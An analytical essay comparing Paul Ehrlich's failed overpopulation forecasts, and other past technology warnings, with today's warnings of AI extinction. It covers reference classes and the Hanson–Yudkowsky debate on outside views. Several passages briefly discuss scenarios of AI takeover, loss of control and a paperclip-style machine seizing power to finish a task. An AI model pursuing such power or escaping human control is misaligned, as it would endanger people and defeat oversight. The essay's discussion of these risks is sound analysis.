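Overpopulation is the best historical example that sceptics of the AI warnings have. The forecasters included scientists who predicted mass death within about a decade, and the most famous of them was still defending the prediction half a century later. By contrast, critics of the gramophone did not predict mass death, and the Year 2000 experts toned down their forecasts as test results came in. Governments shared the fear of overpopulation, and some of their responses were cruel.

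### What Ehrlich predicted

Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford University entomologist known for studying butterflies. He and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks from his lecture notes, and it came out in May 1968 under his name alone. Sales rose sharply after Johnny Carson invited him onto NBC's Tonight Show in February 1970, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*.

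*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. In the 1970s, Ehrlich wrote, "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" despite any crash programmes, and nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He argued that growing more food would only delay the disaster unless governments also controlled population.

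Ehrlich's reasoning began with compound growth. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, its population grows by 2 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles in 35 years rather than 50, because the added people have children too. He put the doubling time at about 37 years for the world and 20 to 35 for poor countries. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads and doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of living. He believed food production in poor countries was already falling further behind population growth every year.

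Paul Ehrlich was bolder in interviews and articles. In 1969 he wrote that most of the people who would die in "the greatest cataclysm in the history of man" had already been born. In 1970 he told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", by which he meant an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. A column in RealClearMarkets reports that he offered the same year to take even money that England would not exist in 2000.

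Some lists of Ehrlich's failed forecasts are unfair. The RealClearMarkets column includes 65 million Americans starving to death in the 1980s, which comes from one of the imagined futures in his book. Ehrlich told readers that these were possibilities, not predictions, and complained to Smithsonian magazine that people kept quoting them as forecasts. But he wrote the prologue as an outright prediction, and he made similar claims on television.

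In the 1971 edition, Ehrlich moved the predicted famines to "the 1970s and 1980s". He also raised his minimum estimate of starvation deaths from 3.5 million in 1968 to 10 million in each year of the 1970s.

The outcomes below come mostly from Reason's 2026 obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. The count of famine deaths comes from the British economist Stephen Devereux, whose figure Smithsonian magazine uses.

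| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | 1968 | Famines killed four to five million people in that decade, mostly because of war |
| The world death rate will rise substantially | 1968 | It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| The planet will lose its capacity to support humanity within 15 years | 1970 | Population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, and life expectancy rose from 57 to 73 |

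Ehrlich had a partial defence, since famines did strike India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s, and people also die of hunger outside famines. The United Nations keeps no official count of such deaths, and in 2009 Ehrlich suggested a total of 200 to 300 million, according to a reference entry on *The Population Bomb*. Even if he was right, that total covers four decades instead of the one in his forecast, and the death rate still fell.

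Paul Ehrlich was much closer on the number of people than on what would happen to them. A population of 3.5 billion in 1968 that doubled in 37 years would reach 7 billion in 2005, and the world reached that number in 2011.

### Why the famines did not come

Farmers grew far more food as new varieties of wheat and rice, along with irrigation and fertiliser, spread through Asia in the Green Revolution. While Ehrlich was appearing on American television, Indian farmers worked out how to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*. India became self-sufficient in food. Worldwide, calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s, according to Reason.

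Ehrlich's forecast was perhaps not strictly a false alarm, since many more people might have starved without the new seeds. The people who bred and distributed them were worried about hunger too. But Ehrlich can't claim credit for the outcome, as engineers do for the lack of major computer failures at the start of 2000, because he had written that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

Paul Ehrlich also mistook crowding caused by migration for overpopulation. *The Population Bomb* opens with a taxi ride through a Delhi slum that gave him "the feel of overpopulation". Delhi had about 2.8 million people in 1966, when Paris had about 8 million. Sunita Narain, who heads an environmental think tank in Delhi, told Smithsonian magazine that most newcomers to the city were migrants looking for work, at a time when the government was moving people from small farms into industry.

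Families became smaller, which Ehrlich had not expected. In 1971 he saw "no sign" that poor countries would follow rich ones towards lower birth rates. He compared optimists who welcomed a falling birth rate to somebody who records five below zero on 21 December and three below on the 22nd, and concludes that spring is coming. The comparison assumed that the fall was not the start of a trend. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that births per mother fell from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9 by 2008, which Ehrlich attributed to education, jobs for women, contraception and the rising cost of children. The United Nations now expects the world's population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080.

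### The bet with Julian Simon

Ehrlich also expected the world to run short of raw materials. The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich misunderstood what a resource is. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or invent a substitute. For example, kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps after refiners learned to make it from petroleum.

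In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price of the metals rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich's side would pay. The price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

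Reason puts the fall in prices at more than 50 per cent, while Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put it at 36 per cent. Inflation probably explains the difference, since the cheque was 58 per cent of the original $1,000 but only about 36 per cent of that sum adjusted for ten years of inflation. All five metals had become cheaper in real terms, which Legal Planet (2026) attributes mainly to technological advances.

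Columnists often treat Ehrlich's lost bet as proof that scarcity is a myth. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, simulated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, buying equal amounts of the five metals each time. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent. The decade he actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for his side. Prices had risen sharply during the 1970s, so 1980 was a bad year to bet on a further rise.

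Winning about six in ten of the 98 periods doesn't vindicate Ehrlich. The periods overlap so much that they amount to only about ten separate decades, and six wins in ten is close to a coin toss. An earlier study cited by Kiel and colleagues found that Simon would have won in five of the century's ten decades, as well as a bet over the whole century. Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* explains Ehrlich's advantage mainly by the collapse in commodity prices after the First World War. A sudden crash makes him lose only the bets that span it, while bets placed just afterwards start from a low price, which favors him.

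The bet between Simon and Ehrlich was a poor test of whether the world was running out of metal, but a better test of Ehrlich's confidence, because he had picked the metals himself. Simon kept proposing another bet on his own terms. *Care to Wager Again?* recounts that Ehrlich and a colleague offered a different one in 1995, which Simon refused.

### Sterilisation and the one-child policy

The worst damage from fear of overpopulation came from policies meant to curb population growth. Under Indira Gandhi, many Indian states required men and women to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay rise. Teachers could expel pupils whose parents refused. Smithsonian magazine reports more than eight million sterilisations in 1975 alone, and *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) gives a similar total for 1976 to 1977. Robert McNamara,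 then head of the World Bank, praised India for moving "to effectively address its population problem". In China the one-child policy led to possibly 100 million coerced abortions, by Smithsonian magazine's estimate, and to millions of forced sterilisations.

Ehrlich had argued in print for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". When an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, suggested sterilising all men with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the American government should have urged India on and sent helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause", according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*. In 1971 he recommended criminal penalties for having more than two children. Demsas goes slightly too far in writing that Ehrlich wanted India to sterilise every man "who he decided had had enough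 children", since the minister set the limit of three. Charles Mann, writing in Smithsonian magazine, correctly says in Ehrlich's defence that he did not advocate the brutality and discrimination of the actual programmes, but compulsory surgery was likely to involve both.

He also praised the "courage and foresight" of the brothers William and Paul Paddock, who proposed that America stop sending food to countries they judged beyond saving, including India. If the United States had followed that advice, it would have cut off food aid just before India's harvests rose sharply.

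It is hard to establish whether Ehrlich's recommendations influenced policy in India and China. India had run a state family planning programme since 1952. After the Second World War, *Time* reported a wave of bestsellers about overpopulation, including one by William Vogt that later shaped Ehrlich's ideas, and the title of *The Population Bomb* came from a 1954 pamphlet. A Big Think article describes a separate group of demographers who worried that rapid population growth would keep poor countries poor, and who helped to alarm those countries' leaders. Mann argues that Ehrlich's statements contributed to a general wave of alarm, and that the World Bank, the United Nations Population Fund and other organisations acted on it, but he gives no evidence that Indian or Chinese officials were following *The Population Bomb*.

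The language of the warnings may have mattered more than any one book. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that images of a "bomb" about to go off encouraged people to look for emergency solutions and to treat parents as uncontrolled sources of harm instead of reasonable people facing a shared problem. Ehrlich called population growth a cancer that "must be cut out".

### Columns that turn Ehrlich on AI

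Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93, and James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who favours rapid technological progress, used the occasion to write about AI. In *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, published in Faster, Please!, he asks readers to imagine a late-night show with 10 to 15 million viewers whose host has a serious talk with Eliezer Yudkowsky once or twice a year for a decade. Ehrlich had similar exposure, appearing about 20 times on Carson's programme. Pethokoukis admits that nobody knows whether such exposure would change minds about AI. His comparison is about how an alarm spreads, and a well-founded warning would spread in the same way if the host liked the guest.

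Archie McKenzie had compared Ehrlich and Yudkowsky three years earlier, a few days after the open letter calling for a pause. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023), published in the Pessimists Archive newsletter and also carried by Big Think, opens with Ehrlich's line about the end coming within 15 years and lets the reader suppose that Yudkowsky wrote it. McKenzie calls both men fatalists who think there is nothing to do but wait for death. He then attacks Yudkowsky for wanting governments to track the sale of AI chips and bomb rogue data centres, which contradicts the charge of fatalism.

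His best argument is about the proposed remedy, a halt to AI research, which he fears would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. He hears "grim echoes" of India and China in it. He overstates the link when he claims that their governments adopted Ehrlich's ideas, but his worry doesn't depend on that claim. He also asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit to being wrong, and predicts that there isn't one. Yudkowsky could respond by betting on something he expects to happen before the catastrophe he predicts, as Ehrlich did with metals.

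Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the American opinion site Issues & Insights published *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). The editorial opens with quotations from Coxon, Greta Thunberg and Ehrlich. It quotes Coxon as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade," but he didn't write that sentence. His post, which the editorial quotes accurately a few lines later, described what the people building AI believe and used "could" instead of "can". The misquotation turns a report of other people's fears into a prediction that resembles Ehrlich's.

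The editors say they would be concerned if they had not heard countless predictions of this kind before. They also cite Jimmy Carter, who warned in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Proven reserves are the oil that companies have found and can profitably extract, so they grow when prices rise or drilling improves. Carter's warning and Ehrlich's both failed for the reason Simon gave. The editors do not explain why that reason would apply to AI.

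### How far the comparison holds

When food runs short, its price goes up. Farmers earn more by growing more, and parents can see what another child will cost. Millions of people responded to scarcity for their own reasons, whether or not they believed Ehrlich. AI has some of this feedback, since customers will drop a product that embarrasses them. But an AI company that spends a year reducing the risk of losing control of AI bears the cost itself, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. And if the danger arrives suddenly, people will have no early signal like a rising price.

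The predicted disasters also differ in size, though the difference isn't clear-cut. Ehrlich wrote that mankind could "breed itself into oblivion", but the forecasts he put dates on were about mass starvation, mostly in poor countries. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that AI has put humanity on a path to extinction unless governments agree to a binding freeze on most advanced research. Scott Alexander, who treats overpopulation as another version of the coffee argument, would add that a biologist's mistake about food is not evidence about AI.

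Risk-concerned writers can also point out that most of them are less certain than Ehrlich, whose prologue expressed no doubt. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Yudkowsky, McKenzie's target, is a better match for Ehrlich. In 2023 he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI, the most likely outcome was the death of "literally everyone on Earth".

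Ehrlich was also forecasting outside his own field. He studied butterflies, while wheat specialists were working to improve the crop. Mann, who has reported on agriculture for 20 years, has met many researchers who share the worry about feeding the world without wrecking the environment, but he can't recall one who thinks failure is even probable. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, helped invent the technology they are warning about. That answers part of the sceptics' case, but knowing how to train a neural network doesn't mean knowing how companies and governments will respond to it, and Ehrlich's forecast failed because he misjudged how people would respond.

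Much of the sceptics' argument holds up despite these replies. Ehrlich saw population rising steeply and assumed that nothing would slow it. Anyone who predicts superintelligence by extending the recent growth in AI capabilities could be making the same mistake, and has to explain why shortages of chips or electricity, or new laws, won't slow that growth. Support from respected people and institutions doesn't make a forecast right either. Politicians of both American parties urged action to lower birth rates, according to The Conversation, and the World Bank paid for programmes. The eminent signatories of the 2023 statement show that many informed people are worried about AI, as many were about overpopulation in 1970.

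The example also shows that a well-intentioned remedy can do great harm. A freeze on AI training would burden a few rich companies rather than the bodies of poor villagers, so the moral comparison with India is weak. But the harm from lost medicines could be large, and a freeze enforced by airstrikes could start a war.

*The Population Bomb* ends with a chapter titled "What If I'm Wrong?", in which Ehrlich answers that people would still be better fed and housed because of the effort to limit population growth. His forecast was wrong, and within a decade of the book's publication India had carried out millions of sterilisations, many of them under the kind of compulsion he had recommended. People who say a halt to AI would be worth it even if the danger proved imaginary are making the same argument, and they need to work out beforehand what harm the halt would do and to whom.

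## Warnings that proved right

The columnists' lists of past scares include failed forecasts, like Ehrlich's, but not warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. They also leave out dangers that nobody noticed until people were already ill. Readers need those cases too to judge how far to trust a new warning.

### Four kinds of case

Cases fall into four groups, according to whether anybody gave a prominent warning and whether serious harm followed.

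| | Serious harm came | Little or no harm came |
|---|---|---|
| **People gave warnings** | New York's overhead wires, asbestos, leaded petrol, cigarettes, damage to the ozone layer (partly prevented) | Fluoridated water, saccharin, swine flu in 1976 |
| **Hardly anyone gave a warning** | Radium paint, X-ray treatment of children's tonsils | The zip, the ballpoint pen and most other inventions |

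Columnists who dismiss AI doom take most of their examples from technologies that drew warnings but proved harmless, while Scott Alexander cites tobacco and leaded petrol, where the warnings proved right. Hardly anyone writes about harmless inventions that alarmed nobody, because they make dull stories. But working out the likelihood ratio of a warning, which is how much more often harmful technologies drew warnings than harmless ones did, requires counting those inventions too, along with the harmful ones that nobody warned about.

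Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1930 government investigators found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined, yet Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. King James I called smoking "dangerous to the lungs" in a 1604 pamphlet. He had no good evidence, and a columnist writing in 1930 about old scares that seemed silly could easily have included his. In 1950 researchers in Britain and America showed that lung cancer patients were far more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily.

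In 1921 the General Motors engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. In 1924 five men who had been making it at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would harm the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before people noticed. A government committee found no good reason for a ban, and the United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. Until then, anyone could have cited the lack of an obvious disaster as evidence against Henderson's warning.

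Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators from about 1930. CFCs seemed ideal until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that they would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Before then, CFCs would have been in the same cell as the zip, so a case can change cells as knowledge improves.

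The ozone warning resembles the AI warnings more than most others, because specialists predicted global harm from theory before anyone had observed it. But chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory and look for the chlorine in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a loss that nobody had predicted in that place or on that scale. Two years later, governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. According to a United Nations estimate quoted by CHE (2013), a health and environment network, action since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Those numbers come from a model of a world without the treaty, but scientists had already measured the thinning directly.

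Hardly anyone warned the people harmed by two early uses of radiation. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, recalls that doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays in 1944. Thousands of children received this treatment, which was considered progressive, and decades later researchers found that it caused thyroid cancer. Between 1917 and 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium, shaping their brushes with their tongues. Eighteen of them had died by 1931. Mazur also argues that some warnings were reasonable even though they proved wrong. Opponents of fluoride in drinking water had a reputation as cranks, and later evidence favoured fluoride, but he thinks health officials were reckless to promote it nationally given what they knew in 1951.

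### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most thorough check on lists of false alarms is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). It builds on a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation, including *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, now on the website of the American Council on Science and Health.

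Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. They did not count a case as a false alarm if the experts disagreed and the disagreement had no good explanation.

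Only four cases passed. Their full list of the 88 divides up as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone loss, asbestos in schools, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, electric blankets |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
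| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can cause harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, with a flu strain similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials feared they could not distribute it fast enough. About 40 million Americans had the injection before the government suspended the programme because of a rare nerve disorder, which struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million others. The epidemic never came. Hansen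 and Tickner still think the decision may have been right given what scientists knew, but the experts had been wrong despite being unanimous, and people died as a result of the vaccination.

The rate of four out of 88, less than 5 per cent, is low largely because of the definition Hansen and Tickner used. They counted mistaken regulations, whereas columnists complain about false warnings. The claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, and it persuaded some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but it isn't counted because no government restricted the vaccine. If every alarm that led to no regulation and every undecided case were false, the total would rise from four to 47, or 53 per cent. That is an upper limit, since some of those alarms were probably sound.

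The "real risk" label is also generous to the people who gave the warnings, because critics often say that a danger was exaggerated rather than imaginary. On acid rain, for example, Hansen and Tickner cite a 1996 American government assessment that found damage to sensitive mountain forests but no known harm to most others. They correctly count acid rain as real, but the label gives little indication of whether the warnings got the size of the damage right. They also list monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators consider it generally safe.

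Cox (2007) made the main published objection in *Regulatory False Positives*. He thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea, but that the criteria could label even nonexistent risks "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts. Hansen and his colleagues replied in the same journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check it.

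They are also open about favouring precaution. They suggest that false alarms may look common partly because industries manufacture doubt. The volume's chapter on the precautionary principle, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, blames much of the opposition to it on "vested interests". This preference is a reason to check their verdicts, as industry funding would be, but it doesn't make any particular verdict wrong.

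A bigger problem is that Hansen and Tickner started with alleged false alarms, so their list can't be used to estimate what share of all warnings are right. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored, but they did not count the ignored dangers in the same way. The agency's first volume chose its cases because early warnings had gone unheeded. All 88 of Hansen and Tickner's cases concern health and the environment, and none tests a forecast of human extinction.

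The chapter is much stronger as a check on other people's lists of false alarms. Even if Cox's objections ruled out half of the 28 risks it counts as real, 14 of the 88 supposed false alarms would still have been real. A columnist who borrows such a list should check each item first.

### Two rival counts

Sceptics of global warming have made their own count, with almost the opposite result. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished manuscript, describes how Green and a colleague collected 71 suggested comparisons and kept 26 that involved forecasts of human catastrophe, expert and media support, and calls for strong action. They judged that none of the forecasts was accurate, and that government action did harm in 20 of the 23 cases where governments acted. A column in The Washington Times (2013) used the 26 cases, including the 1960s fears of famine, to argue against alarm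 over the climate.

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the method but not the way they applied it. In his blog post *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he checked the two cases he knew about. They had coded the radon warning as a forecast in the wrong direction, as if breathing the radioactive gas in people's homes saved lives. Most experts believe that radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner also examined radon and listed it among the real risks.

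Gelman also objected to comparing limited dangers such as radon with the flooding of whole regions. He did not reject such comparisons outright, because people can sometimes estimate a rare disaster from smaller ones if they make the extrapolation explicit. This condition is useful for anyone who compares extinction by AI with smaller technological harms.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest to a fair sample. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his 2004 book in the magazine *Resources*, explains that he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher, Edward Lawless, had described in 1977, and used later science to judge whether each warning was valid. The magazine belongs to the research institute whose press published the book, so its approval means little, but the numbers are Mazur's. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so a little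 over half were right, far more than the columnists assume when they say that nearly all warnings fail.

He also looked for signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared alone also proved right more often than those that appeared amid other scares. The amount of hype made no difference, so lurid headlines are not evidence that a warning is false.

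Some warnings about AI meet these tests better than others. A post on X from an employee who has just resigned is not an ordinary research report, even if he is an expert, and it appeared among plenty of other alarming news. Published experiments on how AI models behave fit Mazur's description better. But he drew these signs from only 31 cases whose outcomes he already knew, and there are exceptions. Rachel Carson, for example, was a writer outside any research institution when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962), and her readers were already worried about other chemical scares.

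### Right by whose standards

*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 blog post defending the people who feared coffee houses and machines, judges a fear by the values of the person who held it. Someone from an earlier century might think our lives much poorer because few of us sing together for entertainment or let children wander alone.

Readers of the post soon replied with warnings that had proved wrong, such as that same-sex marriage would lead to legal bestiality and that Dungeons & Dragons would turn players into satanists. One reader pointed out that an invention or a law is often a milestone in a change that had already begun, so an alarmist may be right about the change but wrong about its cause. In that case, banning the invention would not have prevented the change.

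The podcasters Collins and Collins, who think fears about AI may be misplaced, expect a sound warning to come with a solution people can act on. The warnings about CFCs and leaded petrol did, since people could stop using the products. But the false alarms over swine flu and saccharin also came with remedies, a vaccine and a warning label. A practical remedy therefore makes a warning more useful but doesn't reliably show that it is true.

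### What a fair count would need

Measuring how often warnings prove right would require a list of cases drawn up before their outcomes were known. Mazur partly achieved this by using Lawless's list from 1977, but some outcomes were already clear by then. Lawless also chose cases that had caused a public row, so the list omits warnings that drew little public attention. According to the journal *Choice*, as quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book, there is no comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true. Calculating the likelihood ratio also requires a sample of technologies that nobody warned about.

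The count would also need a common scale of harm. If researchers recorded deaths, for example, they could compare the number predicted with the actual number. Ehrlich's famine forecast for the 1970s was too high by a factor of 40 or more. The radon warning would score well, because the number of cancers was in the thousands, as predicted. Researchers could then report large and small dangers separately, so that a mistake about laundry detergent would not count as much as a mistake about nuclear war.

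Warnings are hardest to judge when people acted to prevent the harm. Calling the ozone warning false because most of the predicted cancers never came would penalise it for being heeded. But if every quiet outcome counted as a success for precaution, no warning could fail. A workable rule would credit a warning with prevented harm only if there is separate evidence of prevention, as there is for the Year 2000 bug. Cases without such evidence would be listed separately. Sceptics and worried writers would have to agree on the rule before they saw which cases it helped.

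Nobody appears to have made a count that meets all these conditions, for technology in general or for forecasts of mass death.

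## Whether AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies

Even an accurate count of past warnings would help a columnist only if the AI warning belongs in the same class as the others. The argument from false alarms assumes this in its third premise, which is the hardest to test because people can group AI with very different sets of past cases and get very different answers.

### One case, many classes

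Suppose a woman of 45 applies for life insurance. She smokes, and she also runs marathons. The insurer's records might show that 2 in 1,000 women her age die each year, 5 in 1,000 smokers, and 1 in 1,000 marathon runners. All three rates are accurate, but she belongs to all three groups, so the insurer can't tell from the records how likely she is to die this year.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They have usually treated it as a flaw in frequentism, which defines an event's probability as how often it happens in a class of similar cases. Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that versions of the rival theories share the flaw, including versions of the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. He thinks part of the difficulty disappears if people accept that every probability is conditional. For example, a person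 has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs. But he concedes that anyone making a decision still needs to know which probability to use.

His argument matters for AI because forecasters often defend a figure such as 10 per cent as only their degree of belief. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape it.

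The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to choose the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. For AI, the narrowest class is superintelligent systems, and it has no members. Broader classes have many members, but most of them barely resemble AI. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer with a million customers, but can't solve it for a single individual. Human extinction is also a single case, so these methods wouldn't solve the problem there either.

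### Five classes for AI

Writers on AI draw on at least five classes of past cases.

| Class | Record | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Many accidents, no extinctions | Extinction is very unlikely |
| Predictions of doom | About eight popular forecasts before AI, none fulfilled | The warnings are probably wrong |
| Warnings by a technology's own builders | A handful, with mixed results | The warnings deserve a hearing |
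| Weapons | Mass killing, then partial control by treaty | The danger is real, but governments can limit it |
| Encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one | Often ruinous for the less capable | Humans could lose control or die out |

Nobody disputes that AI is a new technology, but so were the zip and the hydrogen bomb, and the average danger of new technologies is a poor guide to the danger of either. Similarly, most chemicals are safe to touch, but nobody would rely on that when handling a sample from a nerve gas factory. None of the earlier technologies could make plans or do its designers' work, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will be able to do these things well enough to be dangerous.

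Reason's 2023 column against a pause in AI research puts AI warnings in the class of doom predictions. It cites Russell's odds on nuclear war, Ehrlich's famines, and a 1970 forecast by S. Dillon Ripley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, that three-quarters of animal species would soon be extinct. These forecasts reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Russell was worried about missiles and Ripley about wildlife, so a mistake by one is hardly evidence about the other. A better class would be forecasts that share a flaw, such as extending a trend without asking how people will respond. But readers can only tell whether a forecast has that flaw by examining its reasoning, and once they have done that, they no longer need the class.

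Builders have seldom warned that their own inventions could kill everyone. Szilard, who had patented the nuclear chain reaction, was right that a bomb was possible, but wrong if he thought cobalt bombs would sterilise the Earth. Drexler came to regret the term "grey goo". The programmers who warned about the Year 2000 bug had found a real fault, although experts greatly overestimated how many chips would fail. Three cases with mixed results can't provide a base rate. Builders more often understate the danger. In 1924 Midgley, who had invented leaded petrol, washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show it was safe. A warning from a builder is therefore more surprising than one from a rival, and better evidence if the builder has nothing to gain by it.

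A New York Times editorial published nine days after Coxon resigned, "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again," groups AI with weapons. Mueller welcomed its claim that society can restrain an innovation once it decides to. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* points out that the editorial passes over the hardest part, which is getting people to recognise the danger first. The essayist cites Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima that people can now build things whose effects they can't imagine. Nobody has a picture of losing control of a superintelligence, whereas photographers could record a destroyed city.

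Weapons such as atomic bombs are also easier to restrict, since few people need them for their work. The AI systems that might be dangerous could also write software and help doctors, so restricting them would sacrifice far more benefits. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who saw this difficulty in technology generally. He thought that useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs".

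Writers concerned about AI risk often prefer to compare AI to encounters with a more capable group, especially what happened to other species after humans became more capable. One of Zvi Mowshowitz's readers remarked that foragers drove many large mammals to extinction more than ten thousand years ago without having any concept of extinction. The reader meant that power does the damage, even when intelligence is limited. Scientists still argue over how much the changing climate contributed. If the reader is right, the case also supports Bostrom's point that a species can die out without anyone wishing it harm.

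Putting AI in this class assumes that it is a group with interests of its own, which is the point in dispute. Pinker argued in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays on AI, that people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Evolution made humans compete for territory and status, but engineers need not build that drive into a machine. People also have a say in how AI is designed, which the mammoths did not have with their hunters. Pinker's argument works well against a machine that craves power, but less well against Bostrom's paper clip machine, which takes over only because doing so helps it finish a task.

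Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* puts AI in another class, the "major evolutionary transitions", in which smaller living things that once reproduced independently join into a larger whole and divide up the work, as single cells did when they formed animals. The comparison suggests that people and AI will merge. It is unclear whether this is reassuring, since most cells in an animal can no longer survive on their own.

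### The quarrel over the outside view

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed, about how to choose the class of past events to compare AI with. Hanson took the outside view, looking at the few times when human growth had sharply accelerated, chiefly the beginnings of farming and of industry. He calculated that if another acceleration followed the same pattern, the time the world economy took to double would fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month. He expected the growth to spread through the whole economy, and was sceptical of Yudkowsky's more detailed forecast that a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else.

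Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the same process produces both the old results and the new one, as when students guess when they will finish an essay. He thought a mind able to redesign itself was a different process from farming or industry, so people had to reason about its causes.

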